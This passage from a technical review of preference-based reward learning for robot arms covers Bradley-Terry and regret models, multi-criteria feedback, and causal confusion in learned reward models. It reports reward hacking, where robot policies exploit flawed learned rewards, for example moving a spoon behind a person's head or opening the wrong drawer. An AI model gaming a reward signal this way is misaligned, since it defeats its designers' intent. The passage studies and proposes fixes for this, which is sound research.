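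Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *PrefMMT* that people also judge how well an action suits the situation. For example, they may want a smooth, curved path for a fragile object but accept a direct one for a sturdy object. Their network first looks for patterns over time in states and actions separately, then relates the two. They tested it on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, with 100 human comparisons per task. The average success rate was 73.1%, compared with 63.3% for the plain sum and 62.3% for the Preference Transformer. Removing either stage of the network lowered the average to about 62%.

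Gao and colleagues got less favourable results for learned weights on eight Meta-World tasks with simulated raters. The Preference Transformer did worse than the plain sum on seven tasks with 100 labels and on six with 200. They suspect that the model's complexity is the cause, which seems plausible because the same few labels have to determine the weights as well as the rewards. PrefMMT is even more complex and did better, but on only four tasks.

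Gao and colleagues take the weights from a single demonstration instead. For each step of a clip, their program finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is proportional to e^(−d/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 0.7, which gave their best results, three steps with distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 would get weights of 61%, 35% and 4%.

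With 200 simulated labels, this method achieved an average success rate of 69% over the eight tasks, compared with 42% for the plain sum and 39% for the Preference Transformer. The researchers also collected 200 human labels for each of two tasks. With those labels, their method succeeded 56% and 70% of the time, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer. The researchers did not include the plain sum in this test.

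The weighting gives little weight to faults that are absent from the demonstration. If the demonstrator never drops a plate, a step where the robot drops one is far from every step of the demonstration and gets very little weight, even if the drop is why the clip lost. Fitting then lowers the reward mostly for steps that resemble the demonstration. This may do little harm when judging whether the robot finished the task, but it seems a poor way to learn about gentleness.

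### What comparisons cannot determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data, so some properties of the reward stay unknown. The differences between these functions are sometimes harmless, but they can also change what the robot should do.

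Comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step, because the constant raises both totals by the same amount. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* why this matters when an episode can end early. Suppose a robot gets −1 per step until the plate is on the table, which ends the episode. Finishing in 20 steps earns −20, and hovering above the table until step 60 earns −60, so the robot does better by finishing quickly. If we add 2 to every step, finishing in 20 steps earns +20 and hovering earns +60. A robot trained on the second reward would therefore learn to stall, even though both rewards predict the same answer for every pair of equally long clips.

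Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed very badly in such tasks unless they added a workaround. They suspect this is one reason researchers often give all episodes the same length, which makes the constant harmless. Christiano and colleagues shift their rewards to an average of zero, but this is a convention that doesn't come from the raters' answers. Comparing whole attempts of different lengths does provide some information about the constant, since adding 2 to the reward at each step changes the gap between a 20-step and a 60-step attempt by 80.

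The scale of the learned reward also depends on both how consistent the raters are and how much the attempts differ. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but it increases a difference of 0.8 to 1.6 and raises the predicted probability that raters choose the first attempt from 69% to 83%. If raters choose the first attempt 83% of the time, the attempts may be very different, or the raters may be careful. The scale matters when an engineer adds the learned reward to another one, such as a bonus for success, because it determines which of the two dominates. If the raters never contradict themselves, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, and the final scale depends mostly on when training stops.

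Perfectly consistent answers also don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when the robot has to take risks. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The risky action is better than the safe one if the prize is 11, since it earns 0.5 on average, but worse if the prize is 9, since it then earns −0.5. A perfectly consistent rater who judges by the reward collected would give the same ranking in both cases, with winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. When a rater sometimes errs, the frequency of the errors shows how close two outcomes are, but error-free simulated raters don't provide this information.

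### What raters judge

So far, the model has assumed that raters prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge the quality of the decisions instead, and they propose a measure called *regret*: how much worse a clip leaves the robot than the best possible behaviour would have. If V(s) is the most reward that the robot could still collect from state s, and chance plays no part, then

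regret = V(start) − (reward collected during the clip + V(end)).

The chance of preferring A is then the logistic function of B's regret minus A's regret.

Suppose the gripper is five steps away from a plate and receives a reward of −1 per step. In clip A it moves two steps closer, and in clip B it moves two steps further away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that the rater will have no preference. But A's regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and B's is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that the rater will choose A 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do.

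Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who judged clips of a van making deliveries on a simple grid map. The participants had first learned the rewards, such as +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively. The difference is real, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people tended to prefer the clip that ended in a more promising position.

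The researchers then learned rewards from these answers. Both models always led to near-optimal behaviour with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. It did better even though the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the summed-reward model, which produced worse-than-random policies without it.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in their maze tasks, where human raters often disagreed with a program that added up the benchmark's reward. In one example, the raters considered the robot's heading, which the program did not account for.

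The regret model makes its own strong assumption that raters can recognise the best decision. This is easy on a small grid, but few people know the best way for a many-jointed arm to reach around a glass. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model in which raters judge a partial trajectory by the reward collected so far plus the reward they believe will follow, whether or not they are right. It shows that a robot can infer people's goals from such choices regardless of their beliefs.

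Raters can judge a robot by its decisions or by the outcomes, and luck can make those judgments differ. If a robot grips a plate properly but the plate slips because of a wet patch that no camera could see, only a rater who judges outcomes will hold the slip against the robot. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) investigated whether researchers can influence which standard people use. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved the answers slightly towards the summed-reward model. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging that way.

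Training the raters had a stronger effect, and brought their answers closer to whichever model they had learned. But this did not always improve the learned reward functions. When raters had learned to judge by collected reward, their answers produced worse reward functions than the untrained group's did. The groups in these experiments had only nine or ten people each, and all the tasks were grid games. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step.

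Overall, the evidence favours regret as a description of how people judge short clips. But regret is much harder to use, because V depends on the reward that the model is still learning. Each time the reward changes, the program must re-estimate the best possible behaviour. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that works for rewards built from a few known features. Doing the same for a network that scores camera images would take far more computation.

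So researchers usually fit summed rewards even if their raters judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences. When raters judge by regret, the number fitted to each step is actually the step's *advantage*, which is 0 for the best possible action and negative for anything worse. Using the advantage as a reward still favours the best decisions, because no behaviour can total more than 0. But the zero has to be in the right place, and fitting summed rewards to clips of equal length can't guarantee that. If every number is slightly too high, the robot can again gain by stalling.

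The two models make the same predictions when both attempts start from the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance. Real robots only approximate these conditions, but whole attempts from a standard starting position come much closer than short clips do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories because its simulated raters compare total rewards, and their answers about short segments would not match human judgements. Whole trajectories make credit assignment harder, which the researchers suspect caused some of the noise in their results.

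## Judging several qualities separately

Suppose a robot puts a plate on the table noisily in eight seconds in one rollout, and silently in twenty seconds in another. Neither is clearly better overall, but raters asked to choose will still pick one, some favouring the faster rollout and others the more careful one. Torne and colleagues had this problem with a robot that put toast on a plate. In one attempt it might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast.

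Narrower questions can make raters more consistent. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark particular kinds of error in a language model's answers, such as false statements, and also compare whole answers. People agreed more about each kind of error than about which answer was better, and each task took about six minutes per question. People rating robot videos would probably also agree more about which robot was faster than about which was better.

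### Freeform Preference Learning

In Freeform Preference Learning, Torne and colleagues' method (June 2026), a rater watches two recordings side by side, names the criteria that seem to matter, and judges each criterion separately, choosing the better recording or calling them equal. The program drops the ties.

For the toast task, raters made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs of trajectories, about five per pair. They used 41 different names for their criteria, many of them near-synonyms, and the researchers sorted these into six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up more than 280 times.

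For setting a table and putting a cube in a bowl, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance instead of letting raters choose them. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they also did this for folding shorts. When raters can choose, they can change the criteria as the robot improves. In early rounds of the shorts task, they mostly judged whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they shifted to wrinkles and alignment.

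Asking several questions about the same pair also reduces the time per judgement, because the time spent watching the pair is shared among them. Each judgement was measured to be about 1.85 times as fast as an overall comparison. But a pair with five judgements still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one, so this saves time only if the extra answers are useful.

**The reward model.** A single network handles all the criteria. In the real-robot experiments it is a vision-language model, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, which receives a question such as "What is the score for speed?" followed by images from the trajectory. As described earlier, it produces a score after each image, and the sum is the trajectory's total. If R(A, c) is the total for trajectory A on criterion c, and a rater judged A better than B on that criterion, then

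reward loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(R(B, c) − R(A, c)))].

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the criterion as an extra input. The clattering plate can score 2 points higher than the silent one on speed and 2 points lower on care. The model then gives each of the rater's two answers a probability of 88%, whereas a single score would get one of them wrong. Because the criterion is text, judgements about "fast" should also help the model score "speed".

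**The policy.** The reward model next scores every trajectory in the collection on each chosen criterion. To put the criteria on a common scale, the program subtracts the collection's average μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z = (R − μ) / σ.

A speed score of 1.0 therefore means one standard deviation faster than average, as the reward model judges speed. The program rounds these numbers to one decimal place and adds them to the written instruction. One example for the toast task includes "speed: 0.5, smooth: -0.8" and scores for three other criteria. The policy then learns to reproduce the actions in each trajectory, given its scores:

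policy loss = −Σ ln π(aₜ | oₜ, task, z₁, …, z_K).

The sum runs over all steps of all trajectories, and K is the number of criteria. The actual policy, which starts from Physical Intelligence's openly released π0.5, generates actions by flow matching and minimises a substitute for this loss. At run time, the user writes high scores into the instruction.

This is ordinary imitation with scores added, which let the policy learn from bad attempts without copying them. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, pointed out that a mediocre trajectory is a good example of how to get a mediocre score. When the robot drops a plate, the policy learns what a carefulness of −1.5 looks like, and the user asks for +1.5 instead. The approach also avoids much of the instability of reinforcement learning, although in the paper's benchmarks it still fell well short of the best reinforcement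 learning algorithms.

### Results on the real robot

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with two cameras. The four tasks were setting a table, plating toast, folding a pair of shorts three times and putting a cube in one of three bowls. They ran 20 rollouts of each method on each task.

Three of the five baselines ran on the real arm: plain imitation, imitation with successful rollouts added to the data, and a policy conditioned on a single score for "overall quality". The other two, advantage conditioning and weighted regression, ran only in simulation. Advantage conditioning labels actions by how much they improve the predicted outcome, and weighted regression imitates high-scoring trajectories more strongly.

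Raters gave Freeform Preference Learning several labels per pair and the single-score policy only one, which could make the comparison unfair. To address this, the researchers trained a second version of the single-score policy on many more pairs, so that the number of judgements roughly matched. This version had 1,492 overall judgements for the toast task. Matching the number fully for the shorts task would have taken too long, so they stopped at 1,336, which still took more of the raters' time than the separate criteria did.

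| Task (success rate) | Imitation | Imitation plus successes | Overall score, same pairs | Overall score, more pairs | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set table | 68% | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 15% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube in bowl | 33% | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

Judging the criteria separately beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average. Adding extra overall judgements raised the single-score policy's average only from 33% to 34%, so the number of labels does not explain the gap. The questions raters were asked seem to matter far more.

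But the cube task exaggerates the advantage. Its published instruction is only to put the cube in the bowl, and the scores specify which bowl. A policy without separate scores for the bowls apparently has no information about which one is the target, and choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Including the colour in the baselines' instruction would have been fairer. Without the cube task, the averages are 73% for separate criteria and 40% for the next best method, which is still a large difference. The evidence is weakest for the shorts, where 55% against 30% is 11 successes against 6, and luck could account for some of the difference.

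The separate scores also seem to have helped with credit assignment. In one table-setting rollout, the score for each item changed around the time the robot placed that item. The overall score jumped near the end, when nothing important was happening. This is a single example that the researchers chose, but it fits the results.

### Results in simulation

In one simulated task, the robot had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. In the other, it had to put a square nut on the right-hand one of two pegs. The researchers also tested the same trained policies with the left peg as the goal. The table gives the success rate for the first task and the throughput for the peg tests. Judging by the times in the paper, throughput appears to be the number of successes per 300 time steps.

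| Method | Bread and can (success) | Right peg (throughput) | Left peg (throughput) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Imitation plus successes | 9% | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Weighted regression | 18% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Advantage conditioning | 17% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Overall score, same pairs | 73% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall score, more pairs | 79% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Separate criteria | 84% | 1.19 | 1.24 |

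On the bread and can task, separate criteria did only five points better than the overall score with more pairs. The standard errors over three training runs were nine and six points, so the difference is little evidence of which is better. Weighted regression, which averaged the scores from a reward model trained on the same separate criteria, succeeded only 18% of the time. On this task, conditioning the policy on scores seems to have mattered much more than having several of them. The peg task gives a clearer reason to keep the criteria separate.

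### Fast, and on the right peg

The 200 demonstrations for the peg task included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. Raters judged 100 pairs on speed and choice of peg. The researchers then asked the policy for a fast placement on the right, which no demonstration contained.

The policy put the nut on the right peg every time, in 253 steps on average, faster than any right-peg demonstration. The two single-score policies took 396 and 392 steps. When the researchers asked for the left peg instead, the same policy again succeeded every time and took 242 steps.

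The single-score policies could also switch pegs. They reached the left one in 96% to 97% of attempts, presumably because a low overall score usually went with the left peg. But they took 377 to 391 steps, since one number can't specify the peg and the speed independently.

A plausible explanation is that the robot reaches for the nut and picks it up in much the same way whichever peg comes next. The policy could learn to pick up the nut quickly from the left-peg demonstrations and learn which peg to take it to from the right-peg ones.

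There is no general guarantee that this will work. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied policies conditioned on a single total reward. They proved that, with unlimited data, the average reward falls short of the requested amount by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where ε is the chance that a step has an unexpected outcome, α is the share of the data that earned the requested total, and H is the number of steps. (The request also has to shrink as the robot collects reward.) For a combination absent from the data, α is zero and the bound gives no assurance at all. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that such policies can't, in general, join the good parts of different trajectories. A neural network may still generalise from one score to another, as it apparently did with the pegs,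 but this was one simulated task with two criteria.

### Choosing the scores to request

Someone has to choose which scores to write into the instruction, but the policy has only learned what to do for scores like those in its data. If the instruction asks for much higher scores, such as the highest imaginable score on every quality, the policy has to extrapolate in ways that training does not constrain, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

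Standard units help because 2.0 is a high score on any criterion, but they don't show whether the robot can achieve 2.0 for both speed and carefulness in the same rollout. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) lets the user choose from combinations of scores that the policy has learned to reach. The method keeps the combinations on the *Pareto front*, where no criterion can improve without another getting worse.

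Other projects use simple rules to choose what to request. Kumar and colleagues request a value one standard deviation above the mean of a target distribution, which they shift upwards as better results come in. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, label Physical Intelligence's training episodes with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time they request a quality of 5, no mistakes and a length at the 15th percentile for the task, which is fast but well within the range of the data. Their policy completed fewer tasks per hour when they trained it without these labels. This result supports conditioning on quality in a much larger system, although the labels came from people and a clock rather than a learned reward model.

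Luck causes a different problem. Suppose that placing a plate carefully always earns 0.9, while tossing it earns 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Only tosses ever earn 1, so a policy asked for 1 will toss the plate and earn 0.1 on average. Asking for 0.9 solves this, but sometimes no request does. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a policy that learns perfectly from unlimited data chooses actions in the proportion

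π(action | score) ∝ (how often the data contain the action) × P(score | action).

Suppose a good grip succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the data, and a bad grip succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. Successes with each grip then make up 9% of the data. When conditioned on success, the policy therefore uses each grip half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, although the good grip alone would give 90%. This matters less for tasks where the same action nearly always has the same result, but a real grasp can slip even when the robot repeats an action that worked before.

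Torne and colleagues leave the automatic choice of scores to future work and note that their policy works with a fixed list of criteria. Although the toast raters used 41 names, the policy was trained on only five criteria. If someone later wants the robot to keep crumbs off the table, the reward model will accept that description as input, but its score may be meaningless if it hasn't learned from judgements about crumbs. The policy would also need retraining with the new score. Ai and colleagues randomly leave out labels during training so that their policy still works when one is missing, which lets users drop a criterion but not add one.

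### Adding the criteria up

A more common approach is to combine the criteria into one reward, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, and train the policy to maximise it. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model compared trajectories separately on how well the robot kept to the commanded velocity, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles, where stumbling matters more. The resulting policies matched or outperformed policies trained on an expert's hand-written reward.

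Hand-set weights are easy to adjust but hard to interpret when the rewards are learned from comparisons, because the scale of a learned reward depends partly on how consistent the raters were. A weight of 1.0 on stability may therefore have more or less influence than it appears to, and a new batch of labels can change how much each quality affects the total.

The weights can also come from people. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated household robot with many random weightings of hand-written rewards, so that it could follow any of them later without retraining. They then used a person's comparisons to estimate that person's weights. Someone who needs an object urgently might put all the weight on time, while someone with a sleeping child might put 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on exploring the house. Estimating at most five weights takes far less data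 than learning a whole reward function, but someone has to write the rewards first. The method also assumes that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of those rewards.

That assumption can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose a robot can set the table in three ways, with these scores for speed and gentleness:

- fast and rough: 10 and 0
- slow and gentle: 0 and 10
- moderate: 4 and 4.

If the weights add up to 1, the moderate way always scores 4, while one of the extremes always scores at least 5. No choice of weights will therefore select the moderate way, even though many people would want it. Reymond and colleagues point out that, in general, weighted sums miss the parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards. A policy conditioned on separate scores can be asked for 4 and 4, provided it has learned from similar attempts.

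Separate rewards can also represent people who want different things. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) fitted one reward model per rater and trained six policies, each weighting the raters differently. In a simulated drawer-closing task, one scripted rater preferred progress and the other preferred smooth, low-effort movement. A policy trained on the average of their rewards made little progress on the task, as did one trained on a single reward model fitted to all their answers. The six policies came closest to the success rate of policies trained on the true rewards.

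The comparison favours the set of six policies because Adikari and colleagues score each rater's satisfaction using whichever policy suits that rater best. A household with one robot and two people who disagree would still have to pick one policy at a time. The researchers also tried human feedback, but they used only their own and tested it on a simulated running robot rather than an arm.

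## Making the reward depend on the right visual features

A reward model trained on raters' judgments of gentleness may learn to measure something else. Suppose that in every pair of rollouts, only the arm that set the plate down more gently finished with its elbow bent. A model that scores the elbow could then fit the comparisons as well as one that scores the landing, with the same training loss. A policy trained on the elbow score may learn to bend the elbow and drop the plate.

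Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*. The model relies on something that accompanied the preferred rollouts but wasn't the reason raters preferred them. Correcting it takes rollouts in which the elbow and the landing vary independently, or some other information about which one matters. More comparisons of the same kind don't help. The risk is greater with camera images, which also show the background, the lighting and the colours of objects.

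### Accurate rewards that teach bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the problem. In three simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, and a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers added different amounts of random movement to a good policy and recorded 324 rollouts. A simulated rater then compared every possible pair, 52,326 in all. The reward model received measurements such as positions and joint angles instead of images.

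| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward, because the bad policies collected more of it than the good ones. In the reaching task, the bad policies averaged 45.0, against 3.4 for policies trained on the true reward.

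In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most of the recorded rollouts. The reward model learned to give higher reward to a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. That difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, so the arm folded up and spun. New comparisons didn't expose either mistake because they came from the same kinds of rollouts, which rarely or never showed a spoon behind the head or an arm spinning at full speed.

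Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching. Removing the irrelevant joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input helped a lot in reaching. It didn't help in feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needed.

The reward model's inputs also have to include everything the rater cares about. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of those inputs, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though its inputs also left out the food. A reward model could have the same problem if its camera can't see the underside of a plate, even if the policy doesn't need that view.

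The usual defence is to compare the new policy's rollouts and retrain the reward, as in the training loop described earlier. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, with ten new rollouts in each, and the policies still performed poorly. They call the experiment preliminary, and a longer one might work better. Still, it suggests that a few new comparisons may not fix a reward that relies on the wrong features.

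### The wrong drawer

Much larger reward models that score camera images still make this kind of mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Liang and colleagues' reward model, Robometer, to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17%, but the share of failures in which the arm opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and the share of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is small enough to be chance.

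The same happened when the trained policies ran on a real Franka arm. Those trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 10% for those trained on task completion.

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely above chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this problem because most failures involve little progress and are easy to recognise. The few that matter look like progress, and training makes them more common.

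Luo and colleagues found a fix for training in simulation. After each rollout, the program copies the scene, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. On rollouts from before this training, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for all rollouts fell from 0.32 to 0.27. Wrong-drawer failures therefore went from scoring well above average to scoring below it. In training with the new images, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9. But the fix needs a simulator that can move the objects back, and it doesn't address failures in which the robot handles the right object in the wrong way. To address those, the reward model has to learn from people which visual features matter.

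### Using rankings to train only the image encoder

A standard reward network has to learn both which parts of the image matter and how much reward to give each situation from the same human comparisons. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed using the comparisons only to learn which parts of the image matter. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), then determines the reward from a few videos of the task done well.

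It starts with an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Tian and colleagues took a network already trained on ordinary photographs, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers, and trained only that layer on the rankings.

A rater ranks three videos. Call the best i, the middle one j and the worst k. Training adjusts the encoder so that i is closer to j than to k. If d is the distance between two videos' embeddings, the model's probability for this ordering is

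P = e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with negative distances in place of scores. If the distances are 0.5 and 1.5, P is 73%, and training raises it by moving j closer to i and k further away. If j and k differ mainly in whether the robot kept two objects together, the easiest way to do this is to make the embedding depend on the gap between the objects.

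From this training, the encoder learns only which videos count as similar, not which end of the ranking is good. Expert videos provide that information, since a rollout's reward is higher the more closely its frames match one of them.

### Matching a rollout to an expert video

RAPL measures the distance between two videos by *optimal transport*, which pairs up their frames at the lowest total cost. Each of the T frames in a video carries a weight of 1/T. A plan, μ, states how much weight moves from each rollout frame t to each expert frame t′. Every rollout frame must give away all its weight, and every expert frame must receive exactly its share. If c(t, t′) is the difference between two frames' embeddings, the distance is the smallest possible value of

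d = Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of frames.

Suppose an expert video shows a plate high above a table in the first frame, just above it in the second, and on it in the third. In the rollout, the robot holds the plate high for two frames and then drops it. The cost table gives made-up values for each pair of expert and rollout frames.

| Rollout frame | Expert 1: plate high | Expert 2: plate just above table | Expert 3: plate on table |
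|---|---|---|---|
| 1: plate high | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2: plate still high | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3: plate on table | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The best plan matches each rollout frame with the expert frame of the same number, for an average distance of (0.0 + 0.6 + 0.0) / 3 = 0.2. The rollout's second frame looks more like the expert's first, but matching those two would force the rollout's first frame to match the expert's second and raise the average to 0.7 / 3, or 0.23. Because every expert frame must be matched, skipping the careful lowering reduces the robot's reward.

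The reward for each rollout frame is minus its own part of the cost:

r(t) = −Σ c(t, t′) μ(t, t′), summed over the expert frames t′.

The three frames therefore get rewards of 0, −0.2 and 0, so the penalty falls where the lowering should have happened. The policy gets a reward for every step, but the program can calculate these rewards only after the rollout ends, because the best plan depends on all the frames. If there are several expert videos, the program uses the one that matches the rollout most closely. In practice, it solves an approximate version of the problem that lets each frame split its weight among several matching frames, because this is much faster.

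The result depends on the quality of the encoder. If the encoder responds mainly to the background, every cost in the table might be about 0.4. All plans would then have about the same cost, and the reward would not distinguish a dropped plate from a lowered one.

Matching also ignores the order of the frames, so a rollout played backwards has the same total cost. This matters little when the starting position is fixed and the goal is to put something down, but it could matter for a task such as opening a drawer and closing it again.

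### RAPL's results in simulation

In the main manipulation test, a simulated Franka arm had to push two objects to a goal area. A simulated rater, which supplied 150 rankings, preferred the arm to push them together instead of one at a time. Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly the same as policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the other learned rewards never succeeded much above 10% of the time.

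The baselines help explain why. One was a standard reward network trained on the same 150 rankings and, like RAPL, it tuned only the last layer of the same pretrained network. The others matched frames to expert videos exactly as RAPL does, but used encoders that had not learned from rankings. One of these encoders had learned to track task progress from 500 demonstrations, and its reward would increase when the arm pushed a single object towards the goal. Neither rankings nor matching worked alone, so the benefit seems to come from combining them.

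The comparison with the standard network is not entirely even, though, because RAPL's reward needs expert videos and had ten that the standard network could not use. The standard network was also much more competitive in a simpler two-dimensional world.

Tian and colleagues then varied the number of rankings. The success rate fell gradually, from about 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the standard network's rankings to 300 improved its policies, but they still performed far worse.

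The researchers also measured the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true reward over 100 videos, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. RAPL scored 0.59 and the standard network 0.38. In a harder version, with extra objects in irrelevant colours, the scores were 0.61 and 0.26. The untuned encoders and one tuned on images of the task without rankings all scored between −0.17 and 0.19. The difference between 0.59 and 0.38 seems small next to the difference between 70% and 10% success. As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, agreement on recorded videos is a poor predictor of how a policy will behave when trained on the reward.

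Attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the embedding, fit this explanation. RAPL's encoder concentrated on the objects, the points of contact and the goal area, while the standard network concentrated on irrelevant areas such as the arm and the background. With 300 rankings, the standard network's attention shifted slightly towards the objects but stayed largely on the arm. These maps come from a few example images, so they illustrate the explanation but don't prove it.

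All these rankings came from a simulated rater, but Tian and colleagues later tuned real-robot policies with human rankings and tried the reward on a different arm. The more recent *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses optimal transport but leaves the encoder unchanged. It matches unlabelled clips to clips from just ten labelled pairs, then copies the labels to the unlabelled clips. This relies on a large pretrained video model to represent whatever the rater cares about.

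### Asking raters for their reasons

RAPL makes better use of rankings, but a ranking still doesn't show why the rater put one video first. If the robot handled a red object in every preferred video, the encoder could learn to detect red. A rater could prevent this by giving a reason for the ranking.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". In its method, ReCouPLe, a fixed language model turns the reason into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable encoder turns the trajectory into a vector φ, and the trajectory's score is the dot product φ · θ.

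The program then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

Each part contributes a share of the score, φ_reason · θ and φ_rest · θ. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to φ_reason · θ alone, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. A second term penalises any difference in φ_rest · θ between the two trajectories. A third term keeps φ_reason · θ from making up the whole score.

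With only two numbers per list, suppose ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8). The rater prefers A to B because A's cube is larger. Here are two encoders that could explain the answer:

| | φ(A) | φ(B) | Scores of A and B | Standard loss | Loss on reason's share | Penalty on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference along the reason | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.6 and 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Difference elsewhere | (1, 2.5) | (1, 1) | 2.6 and 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 1.44 |

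The standard loss can't distinguish between the two encoders, but ReCouPLe clearly favours the first. A looser version of ReCouPLe replaces the penalty with a requirement that the reason's share differ more than the rest. This version suits comparisons between trajectories that differ in many ways.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method in simulated scenes where the arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The test swapped the colours. In a second experiment, the background colour associated with the preferred trajectories during training was associated with the rejected ones in the test. The table shows how often each reward model chose the right trajectory. Each row gives the result for the better version of ReCouPLe.

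| Test with colours swapped | Comparisons only, one task | Comparisons only, several tasks | Comparisons and reasons, several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick larger cube (measurements, 2 tasks) | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Place larger cube (measurements, 2 tasks) | 83% | 82% | 94% |
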